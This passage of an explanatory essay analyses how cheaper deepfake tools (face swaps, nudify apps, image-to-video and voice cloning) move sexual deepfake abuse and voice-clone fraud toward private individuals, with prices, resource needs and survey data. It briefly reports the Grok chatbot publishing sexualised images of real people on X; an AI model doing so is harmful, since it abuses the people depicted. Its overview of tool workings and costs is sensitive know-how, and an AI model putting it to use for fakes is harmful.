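# How falling generation costs shift AI misuse from public figures to private individuals

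## What synthetic media is and whom it can harm

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that a generative AI model has made or altered. A generative model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large collection of pictures or recordings and can produce similar ones. Artists and advertisers use these models for ordinary work, but other people use them to show someone doing or saying something that never happened. Such a fake is commonly called a "deepfake". *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) dates the word to November 2017, when a Reddit user published fabricated sexual material made with face-swapping software.

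That origin still affects how researchers use the word. Liu and colleagues examined 659 peer-reviewed papers that defined it, and about 95% of them described replacing one person's identity with another's. Nearly as many assumed an intent to deceive. Only 9% covered images that keep the person's identity but change something else about them. Nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, make images of this kind, and they can do harm without deceiving anyone. The narrower term "sexual deepfake" is more useful here. It means a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person, made without consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that campaigners avoid the older phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies that the person agreed.

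*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) recounts that the first tools required expertise, and that the few people who had it mostly targeted famous women. One photograph or a few seconds of speech is now enough to make a fake. Whether this has shifted the abuse towards private individuals depends partly on what the tools do and partly on which of the people affected by a fake are counted.

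### How the tools work

A face swap puts one person's face into an existing picture or film of somebody else. The result keeps the identity of the inserted face and takes its pose, expression, lighting and background from the footage, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*. The original method used a neural network with one encoder and two decoders. To put Anna's face on Beth's body, for example, the encoder, E, compresses any face into a short string of numbers. One decoder, D₁, learns to rebuild Anna's face from such numbers, and the other, D₂, learns to rebuild Beth's. After training, the operator runs a frame x of Beth through the encoder and then through Anna's decoder. The output, D₁(E(x)), is Anna's face with Beth's expression. The operator had to train a new network for every pair of people, which required many images of both. Many later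 methods don't need training for each pair. A face-recognition network reduces a photograph to a numerical signature of the person, and a general-purpose generator uses that signature to put the face into whatever footage the user supplies, so the user needs only a picture of the face and the footage.

A diffusion image model makes pictures out of noise. During training, each step multiplies the pixel values of the previous version of a picture by √(1 − β) and adds random noise of variance β, which the developers set for each step. This continues until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description.

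A model can't reproduce a private person's face from a written description, so the user has to supply pictures. The user can train a small add-on to the model on a set of photographs of that person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found tens of thousands of such personalised models on public download sites. The user can also have the model repaint part of a single photograph. Cui and colleagues describe fake nudes in which only the clothed areas are synthetic and the face and background come from the original photograph.

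An image-to-video model takes one photograph and a written description and generates a short clip of the person moving. *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (Lyu, 2026) explains that current video models handle a person's identity separately from motion, so the same motion can be applied to different people. They also keep a face stable from frame to frame, whereas older fakes flickered around the eyes and jaw. Unlike a face swap, image-to-video generation needs no existing footage. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes this as expanding the threat from tampering with evidence to fabricating whole events.

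A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. According to *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), making one usually requires a text, which supplies the words, and a sample of the person's speech, which supplies the voice. The system works out how the words should sound, predicts the acoustic features of that speech in the sampled voice, and turns the features into a waveform. In a variant called voice conversion, the user speaks the words and the system renders them in the other person's voice. According to Lyu, the sample needs to be a few seconds long. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that a sample with little intonation can produce flat speech even where the text calls for strong emotion, which would matter to a criminal trying to fake a panicked telephone call from a calm holiday video.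 The paper also describes a training method that reduces the problem.

All four tools need a sample of the appearance or voice of the person being imitated, but the pose, movement or words can come from elsewhere. The size of the sample needed and the cost of the rest of the process have changed a great deal since 2017.

Three kinds of abuse use these tools against private individuals. In school deepfakes, pupils make or share sexual deepfakes of their classmates. In voice-clone fraud, a criminal phones someone in the cloned voice of a relative and claims to be in trouble and need money at once. The FBI was still warning about this scheme in 2026 (Click2Houston, *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress*). In financial sextortion, a criminal threatens to release sexual images, real or fake, unless the victim pays.

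### The depicted person and the deceived or coerced person

Writers on deepfakes use the word "target" for different things. In the face-swap survey by Li and colleagues, the target is the picture that receives the new face. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of a now-closed website where people traded sexual deepfakes, the target is the person whose likeness is abused. In the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), the targets are the people criminals defraud.

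It is safer to name the roles of the people a fake can harm than to use one word for both. The depicted person is the one whose face, body or voice the fake imitates. The deceived or coerced person is the one somebody uses the fake to trick or threaten. These can be the same person but often are not.

A fake advertisement in which a well-known actor seems to recommend an investment scheme can harm both the actor, a public figure who may suffer some embarrassment, and the private individuals who hand over their savings. The FBI notice mentions both fake celebrity images that promote worthless products and fake videos for investment fraud. A researcher who collected a thousand such advertisements and identified the faces would conclude that the abuse falls on celebrities, and would miss everyone who lost money.

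Suppose a criminal clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother. The grandson and grandmother are both private individuals. The grandson is the depicted person and may never learn of the call unless she tells him. The grandmother is the deceived person, and the fraud works only if she believes what she hears.

Unlike a scam, a fake nude of a classmate harms the person depicted, and it can do so even if everyone who shares it knows that an app made it. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2025) makes this argument about the sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. They were so extreme that few viewers were likely to think them real, but they still linked Swift to sexual acts in viewers' minds, which was distressing enough. *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* similarly treats the depicted person's objection and the deception of viewers as separate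 factors in judging whether a deepfake is morally wrong. More convincing fakes will therefore help scammers rob more people, but they need not make matters much worse for the classmate, whom even a crude fake can seriously harm.

When a criminal threatens to publish a fake nude unless the person in it pays, the person depicted is also the person coerced. She is not deceived, since she knows she never posed for the picture. The pressure comes from what her friends, parents or employer might think, or simply from the prospect of their seeing it. Ding and colleagues also count a threat to create such an image for financial gain as sextortion, so the criminal need not have made anything yet. If the criminal sent the demand to her parents instead, they would be the people coerced, though she would still be the person depicted.

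These roles do not cover everyone a fake can hurt. Hutiri and colleagues reviewed 35 reported incidents involving synthetic speech and grouped the people affected by their exposure to it: some are the subject of the voice, some interact with it, and some are harmed without hearing it. Their clearest example is "swatting", in which a caller uses a synthetic voice to report a bogus bomb threat. The caller deceives the police, but the people whose home or school the police burst into may be harmed most. Han and colleagues point out that face swaps also use the bodies of sex workers who, like the people whose faces are added, never agreed to it. In elections, scholars at the University of Bergen and elsewhere have discussed harm to candidates, voters and the electoral system. For the question of who is harmed as fakes become cheaper, though, the depicted person and the deceived or coerced person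 matter most.

### Public figures and private individuals

A public figure is widely known to strangers, while a private individual is known mainly to family, friends, classmates and colleagues. Most people clearly fit one definition, but counting each group requires a rule for the rest, and the rules in use differ by a factor of a hundred.

Studies and platforms set different follower thresholds for who counts as a celebrity or public figure. Cui and colleagues treat influencers with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform as celebrities. The marketplace that Han and colleagues studied officially allowed only celebrities to be depicted, and required 100,000 followers on most platforms and 200,000 on TikTok, though it did little to enforce this. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, sets the line at one million. Somebody with 50,000 followers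 is therefore a celebrity in one study of sexual deepfakes, too obscure for the site in another, and a private individual to the company that hosts the account. None of these thresholds has much theory behind it. Facebook once used 100,000, but when its staff reviewed the rule in *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), they noted that there was "no documented rationale" for it and proposed one million. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses a description instead, "influencers, celebrities, or other people of public renown", which leaves borderline cases to whoever labels the data.

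The problem is not confined to follower counts. Facebook's earlier rule covered anyone elected to a government position, including local councillors. Meta's present rule names officials and candidates at state and national level, so a small-town councillor now qualifies only through heavy news coverage or an unlikely number of followers. Several thousand strangers in her town still know her name, just as they did under the earlier rule.

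A teacher holds no public office and usually has no large following, so most rules would class a teacher as a private individual. That seems right, although hundreds of pupils and parents may recognise a teacher they have hardly spoken to. The abuse itself can also change the classification. Meta's intermediate category, the "limited scope public figure", includes people who become famous involuntarily, so a teacher whose case reached the national news might fall into it.

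Follower counts can also misclassify public figures as private individuals. Han and colleagues found more than 300 sexual deepfake videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had little or no following on social media. A rule based on follower counts would class these newscasters as private, although people who read the news on television are almost by definition known to strangers.

Celebrities are also hard to identify in practice because an image doesn't show how many followers a person has. Cui and colleagues had a commercial AI model decide whether each image showed a celebrity, then checked the answer with a second pass. This process labelled 88 of 100 test images correctly. Their low threshold for celebrity should raise the celebrity count, while any failure by the model to recognise minor influencers would lower it. The net effect is hard to judge, and they acknowledge that it is difficult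 to draw the line between celebrities and other people.

The larger weakness of these rules, to my reader's likely surprise, is that fame stands in for two different things.

A person's fame affects how much material a stranger can find, but it is a poor guide to whether the attacker knows them. Cavedon-Taylor describes the case of "Jodie", a British woman who found deepfakes of herself online and learned that a close friend from university had made them. If she had had 12,000 followers, Cui and colleagues' rule would have classified her as a celebrity, even though the friend had picked her because he knew her.

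The shift from public figures to private individuals can mean a change in who is depicted or a change in who is deceived or coerced, and the two need separate evidence. Cui and colleagues report a shift in who is depicted, which researchers can study by collecting fakes and identifying the people in them. To study who is deceived or coerced, they need police complaints, surveys or bank records, which often omit whose face or voice the criminal used. For sextortion with a fake nude, a single count could measure both changes, since the person in the picture is normally the person under threat. For investment fraud, the two counts can move in opposite directions. If criminals put out more advertisements with famous faces, the share of public figures among the people depicted rises while more private individuals lose their savings.

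## What it takes to make a fake of a chosen person

Generation cost is the money, time, skill and source material (photographs, video or recordings of the person) needed to make one usable fake of a chosen person. These can partly substitute for one another. Someone with money can hire someone with skill, and a skilled person can get by with fewer photographs. All four requirements have fallen since 2017, but unevenly. An attacker no longer needs technical skill or more than one picture, which is a larger change than the fall in prices. Prices get the most attention, but for still images they were already low in 2019.

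### Images and video

In 2018 a man asked members of a deepfake forum to make a sexual video of a woman in her forties. He supplied 491 photographs of her face, many from her Facebook account, and said he would pay for good work. A team of forum members delivered the video two days later. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019), described the case and put the going rate for such requests at about $20. Even the early tools could be used against private individuals like her, but the man needed hundreds of photographs and several people who knew how to use the software.

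A beginner working alone had a harder time. In *I created my own deepfake*, Lee (2019), a technology reporter, put the face of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, onto footage of Mark Zuckerberg testifying before Congress. The project took him two weeks and cost $552. He spent the money on rented computing and trained the software for a week on 2,598 images of Data and 2,224 of Zuckerberg (Daily Dot, 2019). Lee thought the result was "fairly convincing" for a first attempt, but Daily Dot's writer thought it was not convincing at all.

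Lee got those images from only nine minutes of film of Data and seven of Zuckerberg, because each second of video contains a couple of dozen frames. Anyone with a few minutes of clear footage online had therefore already published enough images for a fake. The investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how the creator of one fake extracted thousands of images of a young German make-up blogger's face from a hair tutorial. Someone who appeared only in a few holiday photos was much harder to fake well.

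Making a good face swap still took a lot of material and effort in 2023, when Han and colleagues collected posts from MrDeepFakes. Experienced members advised newcomers to gather 3,000 to 15,000 images of the person's face, with varied angles and expressions, and to buy a graphics card with at least 11 or 12 gigabytes of memory. The software was free but awkward to use, and about half the threads in the relevant sections were requests for help with it.

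People who couldn't do all this themselves could pay someone who could. Sellers on the forum charged $87.50 for a custom video on average, and over a third of the quotes were for $100 or more. These figures come from only 58 posts, because most buyers and sellers negotiated in private. The amounts ranged from $1 to $1,500, but both extremes were unusual. The $1 offer was for a one-minute video within half an hour, with restrictions on what the scene could contain. The $1,500 was a moderator's guess at what a special-effects student might charge for a scene that the moderator thought AI could not produce. Moderators warned buyers that anyone charging less than about $50 would do a bad job.

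A custom video was priced at $20 in 2018 and $87.50 in 2023, though the two figures come from different sites and probably reflect different standards of work. Han and colleagues couldn't tell from public posts whether prices had changed. Custom work is still sold despite cheaper alternatives. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-generated sexual content on an ordinary freelance website, most of them advertising features that could produce deepfakes. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025.

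However, people became able to do more without hiring anyone. The personalised image models described earlier need far fewer pictures than a traditional face swap. Hawkins and colleagues found that people could train such a model in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Some of the most popular models used around 200 photographs. They counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

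That is about 430 downloads per model, so the effort needed to make a fake depends on who is in it. Somebody has probably already trained a model of any given film star, and everyone else can use it for free, but a user who wants to fake a colleague has to find the photographs and do the training. This technology may therefore have reduced the effort of faking celebrities more than the effort of faking anyone else.

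Hawkins and colleagues describe the training as widely accessible on consumer computers. Cui and colleagues, writing about video models that need the same 24 gigabytes, say this is still out of reach for many users. Users can rent a suitable machine, as Lee did, so the difference matters less than it seems to. But renting and setting one up is a small technical hurdle, and most people never attempt it.

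Nudify apps remove that hurdle too. The user uploads one photograph and clicks a button, and the company supplies the model, the hardware and the expertise. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) audited 20 of these websites in July 2024. On the 19 that automated the work, the cheapest paid plan cost an average of 31 cents an image and ranged from 6 cents to $1. Eight sites also offered a free fake nude, but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark to make the user pay. A shorter article about the same research, *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), mentions waiting times of barely 15 seconds.

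These are advertised prices, and the researchers did not check how good the images were because they declined on ethical grounds to upload anyone's picture. The six-cent price is per image within a paid plan, so a buyer who wants a single picture may have to spend more.

A fake nude image has cost about a dollar or less for most of the time since 2019, so price cannot explain much of what has happened in that period. The Washington Times (2019) cited a report by the research company Deeptrace about an undressing app that charged $1 a photograph, or $20 for a month of unlimited use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) also gives $1 an image as the low end of the market. Gibson and colleagues found a lower minimum, presumably because they looked at different sites. Ease of access might explain more. The Institute found 163 nudify sites that people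 in the United Kingdom could open in April 2026, and only two of them checked that users were adults.

Video took longer to reach the same point. In 2023 Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a video of himself giving a talk he had never given. WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* reports that he used one photograph and 60 seconds of audio. The delivery was stiff and the mouth moved strangely, but the video took far less time to make than Lee's two weeks. Mollick's own account, One Useful Thing's *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself*, reports that the video service cost $5.99 a month and took two minutes.

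By early 2026 people were regularly using image-to-video models for this kind of abuse. Cui and colleagues found that video made up about a third of the sexual deepfakes they collected from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that most clips lasted five to eight seconds. Video is still more expensive. For one family of models, they calculate that a clip costs about 17 times as much as an image when the user pays the developer to run the model. Running models at home takes about 24 gigabytes of graphics memory for video and 8 for images.

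### Comparing $87.50 with six cents

The average MrDeepFakes price is about 1,460 times the lowest nudify price. For several reasons, this does not mean that sexual deepfakes became 1,460 times cheaper.

The two prices are only about a year apart and describe two products that were on sale at nearly the same time, so the ratio doesn't really measure a fall in price. It also compares an average with a minimum. Using the 31-cent average instead of the minimum reduces the ratio to about 280. In their shorter article, Gibson and colleagues use an average of 64 cents, which doesn't match their full paper, and get a gap of two orders of magnitude.

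More importantly, the forum price was for a video that a skilled person made to order, while the nudify price was for one still picture from an automated service. One of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues audited had people do the work with AI tools and charged $20 an image, about 65 times the automated average for much the same product. That ratio is probably the best available estimate of what automation saves. If a nudify service charged 17 times as much for a video as for a still, the average clip would cost a little over $5, or about a seventeenth of the forum price. That calculation borrows the ratio between video and still prices from a general-purpose model, and a forum buyer would probably expect more than eight seconds of video for the money. Still, both rough adjustments suggest that automation made a comparable fake tens of times cheaper, rather than more than a thousand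 times.

The ratio leaves out the other three parts of generation cost, which changed at least as much. A buyer on the forum had to find a seller, negotiate, and wait for the work. One customer, who had apparently commissioned a fake of a partner from a few photographs, reported getting it within a week. Buyers also had to tell a stranger what they wanted, which must have put some people off. People who use a nudify app don't have to do any of this.

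### Voices

Around 2019, a high-quality voice clone could take a lot of work. FlowingData's *making a convincing deepfake* (2020) describes an art project in which Richard Nixon appears to announce that the moon landing has failed. An actor, Lewis D. Wheeler, spent days in a studio listening to hundreds of snippets of Nixon's speeches and re-recording each one with the same rhythm and intonation, so that the software could learn to turn one voice into the other. The artists had high standards and a cruder fake would have needed less work, but a clone of this quality was too laborious to make on a whim.

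Mollick's 2023 clone needed only 60 seconds of his speech. He judged the voice solid but hoped it wouldn't fool anyone yet.

The best evidence on prices since then comes from consumer organisations that tried the products. In March 2025 the American group Consumer Reports assessed voice-cloning products from six companies. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of them did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio on those four. According to NBC Miami, four of the six services were free and the other two charged $5 and $1.

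More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) described tests of one of the same six companies. The product could clone a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds. Opening an account required only an email address, and the main check on consent was a box that the user ticked. Law students wrote the complaint to persuade regulators to act, but its description of the product comes from using it. Cloning was free when Consumer Reports tested the company, but by July 2026 it came with a plan costing $19 a month, billed as $228 for the year. The complaint also says that users could get round the paywalls. The price of voice cloning has not fallen steadily since 2025, when it was already low.

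How much speech a voice clone needs depends on the system. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) found that the clone's resemblance to the speaker fell sharply with samples under two seconds and levelled off at about four. For the Turkish speech system in *Alania-2* (2026), the resemblance kept improving until the sample reached 20 to 30 seconds, the length its developers recommend, though the system accepts as little as three. A voicemail greeting or a short clip on social media would be long enough for either system.

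Both papers scored the resemblance with software, which does not compare voices the way people do. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. The clones were made from real recordings that lasted about 12 seconds on average. People are not very good at matching voices even when both recordings are real. When listeners heard two real recordings of the same speaker, made on different occasions, 69% of their answers were "same". The figure fell only to 59% when one of the recordings was a clone of that speaker. For recordings of two different people, it was about a quarter.

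*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites another experiment with a higher figure, in which listeners took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. The two experiments used different cloning systems and tests, so their results need not agree. Neither measures how often a family would believe a call. In more than three quarters of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not name the speaker, whereas a grandmother has known her grandson's voice for years. But she would not know to compare voices, as listeners in an experiment do.

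Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to live conversation. *Alania-2* produces its first sound in around a tenth of a second, shorter than many pauses in ordinary talk. If a criminal types each reply, the other person will notice the wait, but a language model can write replies quickly, and voice conversion lets the criminal speak instead of typing.

### From four steps to one

Using a fake against someone takes more than generating it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older process for sexual deepfakes into four steps. The user had to get a suitable tool, obtain pictures of the person, generate the fake in private, and then distribute it elsewhere. Each step took some effort, and the user could give up at any of them.

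Nudify apps made the first three steps much easier. Gibson and colleagues mention that some sites even offered to collect the photographs from Instagram. But the user still had to decide what to do with the resulting file.

A chatbot inside a social network can merge all four. Grok is built into X, where people post their photographs. A user can reply to a picture with a public request to change it, and Grok publishes the altered version in the same conversation, as it did with sexualised pictures of real people in 2025 and 2026. The user doesn't need to find a tool, save a photograph or look for an audience. The person in the picture may well see the fake, since it can appear directly beneath her own post.

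Combining generation and publication also removes a pause. Someone who had made a fake in private used to have to decide separately whether to publish it, and some people presumably thought better of it. With a public chatbot, requesting the picture also publishes it. Fontana and colleagues count the earlier gap between production and distribution among the burdens of the old process. For an impulsive user, it may have mattered more than the dollar price.

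### The costs that did not fall

None of this helps a criminal to collect money. Someone who defrauds or extorts a stranger still needs an account or some other way to receive the payment, and has to move the money on before a bank or the police can stop it. Even companies that sell fake nudes have trouble taking payment. Of the 20 that Gibson and colleagues examined, 17 accepted cryptocurrency and five accepted nothing else. Four offered discounts of 10 to 20% to customers who paid in cryptocurrency. They probably would not give up that much revenue unless ordinary payment methods were costly or unreliable for them.

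Cheaper fakes also leave most of the work of persuasion to the caller. When the Consumer Federation of America tested cloned voices, one script had a grandchild say he had been in a car accident and needed $5,000 for bail. The product generated the audio without blocking the request. In a real call, the grandmother might ask which police station he was in, or say she was going to ring his mother, and the caller would have to think of a convincing answer. The voice clone would only make that answer sound like her grandson. A language model might supply the answer itself, but that would be a separate change from cheaper voice cloning and would need its own evidence.

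A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate faces neither of these problems, since he isn't asking for money and doesn't need anyone to believe the picture. Like the fraudster, he does face some risk of punishment, which a cheaper tool doesn't reduce. It is less clear how large that risk has been. The woman whose 491 photographs ended up on a forum in 2018 never found out who had posted them. Han and colleagues quote a MrDeepFakes staff member who told other users he would move on to other work if the law banned sexual deepfakes, and another post complaining that stricter laws had already made fakes harder to sell. But Cuevas and Ribeiro, whose study Fontana and colleagues cite, found that a new regulation in the United States did not suppress activity on three forums where people make sexual deepfakes.

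## The argument that lower costs put private individuals at risk

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, appeared in 2018, when a convincing fake still took skill and hundreds of photographs. It predicted that as AI made attacks of any kind cheaper, more people would be able to carry them out, each attacker could carry out more of them, and some people who had not been worth attacking would become worth it. Cui and colleagues apply similar reasoning to sexual deepfakes. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

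1. Some people want sexual deepfakes of people they know.
2. A fake of a celebrity has a large audience and a fake of a private individual has a small one, so when fakes are expensive, only those of celebrities are worth making.
3. The cost of a fake has fallen below what one person would spend on a fake of one acquaintance.
4. Nothing else stops the people who want these fakes.

If these premises are true, the number of private individuals depicted will grow faster than the number of public figures depicted. Cost is not quite the only thing that stops people, but the conclusion doesn't require it to be.

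### When a fake is worth making

Suppose that n people will see a fake, that it is worth v dollars to each of them on average, and that it costs c dollars to make, counting time and trouble as well as money. Someone will make it if

n × v > c.

Suppose a celebrity fake has 100,000 viewers and is worth one cent to each, or $1,000 in total. Suppose also that a pupil wants a fake of a classmate for himself alone and values it at $5. Only the celebrity fake is worth making at $87.50, the average price of a custom video on MrDeepFakes, but both are worth making at six cents, the lowest nudify price. These prices are for different products, but the example works as long as one price is above $5 and the other is below it.

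At one cent per viewer, a fake that costs $87.50 needs 8,750 viewers to cover its cost. The median video on MrDeepFakes had about 14,300 views, according to Han and colleagues, though some were presumably repeat views. Fakes of private individuals don't get audiences that large. On 4chan, Cui and colleagues found fakes of one celebrity in 38 threads, while fakes of private individuals rarely appeared outside the thread where they were first posted.

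The condition assumes that the maker benefits from what viewers enjoy. Some creators on MrDeepFakes did, by taking donations or selling downloads for $2 to $32, and others may have been content with admiration. If the maker in the example gained only a tenth of the $1,000, the celebrity fake would still just cover its cost.

Even a small audience can also matter a great deal to someone who wants to hurt the person depicted. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia. One man, angry after a break-up with an employee, altered pictures of her and sent them to WhatsApp groups from their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. A man that angry might well have paid $87.50. High costs probably never did much to stop people like him, and mainly deterred those who would pay only a few dollars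 for a fake.

If this argument is right, cheap tools should have brought in more people who are merely curious or showing off. That fits a recent survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026). *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the most common reasons for creating a fake were to experiment with the technology and to show off. Only 22% of creators said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation. Without the same survey from 2018, though, it is hard to know whether the mix of motives has changed.

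The example also implies that a price cut matters only when it brings the price down to what someone is willing to pay. The pupil who values a fake at $5 will buy it as readily at 31 cents as at six cents. Fake nudes have cost about a dollar since 2019, so any growth since then must have come mostly from something other than price.

Time may account for most of the $5. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) mentions that someone with one clear picture of a face could make a 60-second sexual video for free in under 25 minutes. If the pupil values his time at $10 an hour, 25 minutes is worth a little over $4. With an app that takes 15 seconds, the time he spends is worth almost nothing.

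The cost still has not fallen far enough for everyone who wants a fake. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests for sexual deepfakes on one 4chan board in 41 days in early 2026 and matched fewer than a quarter to a response, though their method missed some responses. Whether or not they got a response, these people had asked a stranger instead of using an app. Some probably wanted a video, or did not want to pay even a few cents.

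### More acquaintances than celebrities

Han and colleagues identified 3,803 people in the videos on MrDeepFakes, and Cui and colleagues found 2,700 celebrities on 4chan. A generous definition of celebrity might raise the number of possible targets to tens of thousands. In a country of 50 million adults who each know 150 others, there are 7.5 billion pairs of a possible maker and an acquaintance. If one pair in 100,000 led to a fake, there would be 75,000 fakes, mostly of different people.

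Counting pairs overstates the demand for new celebrity fakes, because one fake can satisfy thousands of people. The same 50 million adults could each pick any of 3,000 celebrities, which makes 150 billion pairs, but someone who wants a fake of a film star can usually find an existing one. A fake of a neighbour almost always has to be made.

Demand for celebrity fakes is also concentrated on a few people. Each of the ten people depicted most often on MrDeepFakes appeared in 400 to 900 videos. Another video of one of them increases the number of fakes but not the number of people depicted. The argument is therefore stronger as a prediction that private individuals will make up a growing share of the people depicted than that they will appear in a growing share of the images.

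### Abuse before generative AI

Private individuals were victims of sexual image abuse long before anyone could make a fake with one click. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes how perpetrators made fakes by hand in Photoshop before nudify apps automated the work. In a 2022 survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which Flynn and colleagues cite, over 14% said that someone had created, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. Around 8% admitted to doing this to someone else.

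Many perpetrators didn't need to alter any images. *youth produced images are majority child sexual abuse materials categories* summarises a survey in which people aged 18 to 28 described 3,254 episodes of image abuse from before they turned 18. In 86% of the episodes, young people had produced the images themselves. Of the adult perpetrators, 59% were people the victim knew offline.

The surveys don't show an obvious rise in abuse between 2022 and 2026. In the 2026 survey, 3.2% of adults said they had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes. Another 1.4% said they had done so with images altered without AI, and 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved. The total is about 5%, down from 8% in 2022. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the two surveys covered different countries and may have defined the abuse differently. But the figures don't support the claim that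 cheap tools have caused a large increase in abuse.

The best reply is that the older methods limited who could abuse whom. To share a real intimate picture, a perpetrator had to get hold of one, which was easier for partners and former partners. Editing a photograph by hand took some skill. A nudify app needs only an ordinary photograph, so a colleague with no intimate pictures of the victim and no editing skill can now make a fake one. Among the victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed, one blamed a friend and another blamed a colleague whose romantic interest she had not returned. In the 2026 survey, more than twice as many people had used AI as had used other editing tools.

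Some people who make sexual deepfakes would have used another method of abuse without AI. Seven of the ten perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed had also abused real images. Their deepfakes may have replaced real images or added to them. The number of sexual deepfakes can therefore grow faster than the number of people who suffer image abuse, and it is hard to know how much faster.

### Demand that grows with supply

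The supply of fakes can create demand as well as meet it. The argument leaves this out because it starts with people who already want a fake of someone they know and can now get one with cheap tools. Cui and colleagues identified 61 people on 4chan who regularly made fakes, many of them for others. These providers had started the five threads that attracted the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. Some people probably asked because somebody was offering, although the providers might just have posted when the board was busy. Other users posted links to nudification sites in ways that looked like advertising.

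Friends can have the same effect. One man told Flynn and colleagues that his friends were "in awe" of his fakes and asked how he had made them. Another perpetrator had no particular grievance and just wanted "to see what's possible". People like this may not have wanted to make a fake until they found out how easy it was.

If demand for AI fakes rises with supply, lower costs are more likely to put private individuals at risk, because more of them would be depicted. The size of the increase would also be much harder to predict. A forecaster couldn't estimate it from how many of the people who wanted such fakes in 2018 can now afford one, because that would leave out any new demand.

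Some of the new demand might also fade. Friends are impressed by a fake partly because they think it was hard to make. Once everyone in the group has the same app, a fake impresses them less, and v falls along with c. Curiosity about a new tool should wear off too. Neither change would reduce demand from people who want revenge or sexual gratification.

### Conscience, law and photographs

Most people could now make a sexual deepfake of someone they know, and most have not done so. Many do not want to, and others think it is wrong. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* summarises surveys from various societies in which people overwhelmingly condemned making and spreading intimate images without consent.

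Han and colleagues describe an economic model by Kshetri that counts psychological costs as well as money and time. The condition can include these. If g is the guilt a maker expects to feel, in dollars, and r is the punishment he expects, allowing for the chance that he gets away with it, he makes the fake when

n × v > c + g + r.

Suppose the pupil would pay $10 to avoid feeling guilty. He will not make a fake worth $5 to him, even if the app is free. With c at six cents, his decision depends almost entirely on g and r, so a cheaper app would change little. This limits the argument more seriously than the existence of older forms of abuse does, because it suggests that future price cuts will matter much less than past ones.

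Technology can still reduce guilt and the fear of punishment. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argues that people are more willing to attack when they feel anonymous and distant from their victims. Typing a request into an app might feel less like abuse than spending an evening editing a woman's photographs. People also make exceptions for themselves. A man who put fake sexual images of his former partner on dating apps told Flynn and colleagues that he wouldn't do it "to just anyone". He had also avoided pictures that could be traced to him, so he was presumably thinking about the consequences.

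In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) found that people in countries with specific laws against such images still reported making or sharing them, and concluded that the laws were inadequate. But some people would still report this in a survey even if the laws had deterred half of all would-be perpetrators. Testing whether a law deters anyone requires comparing similar places with and without it, or the same place before and after it took effect.

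A lack of public photographs protects people mainly from strangers. Someone who posts nothing online may still appear in a class photograph or a friend's holiday album, and a classmate with a phone can take a picture. In one South Korean case, a student made sexual deepfakes of her teacher from the teacher's family wedding photographs.

The fourth premise is false as stated, because many things besides cost stop people. The argument needs only the weaker claim that these things don't stop enough people. If 3.2% of the 50 million adults in the example took part in this kind of abuse, there would be 1.6 million perpetrators. Conscience and law could therefore restrain more than 95% of adults and still leave enough perpetrators to depict far more private individuals than there are celebrities.

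### Celebrity fakes can increase too

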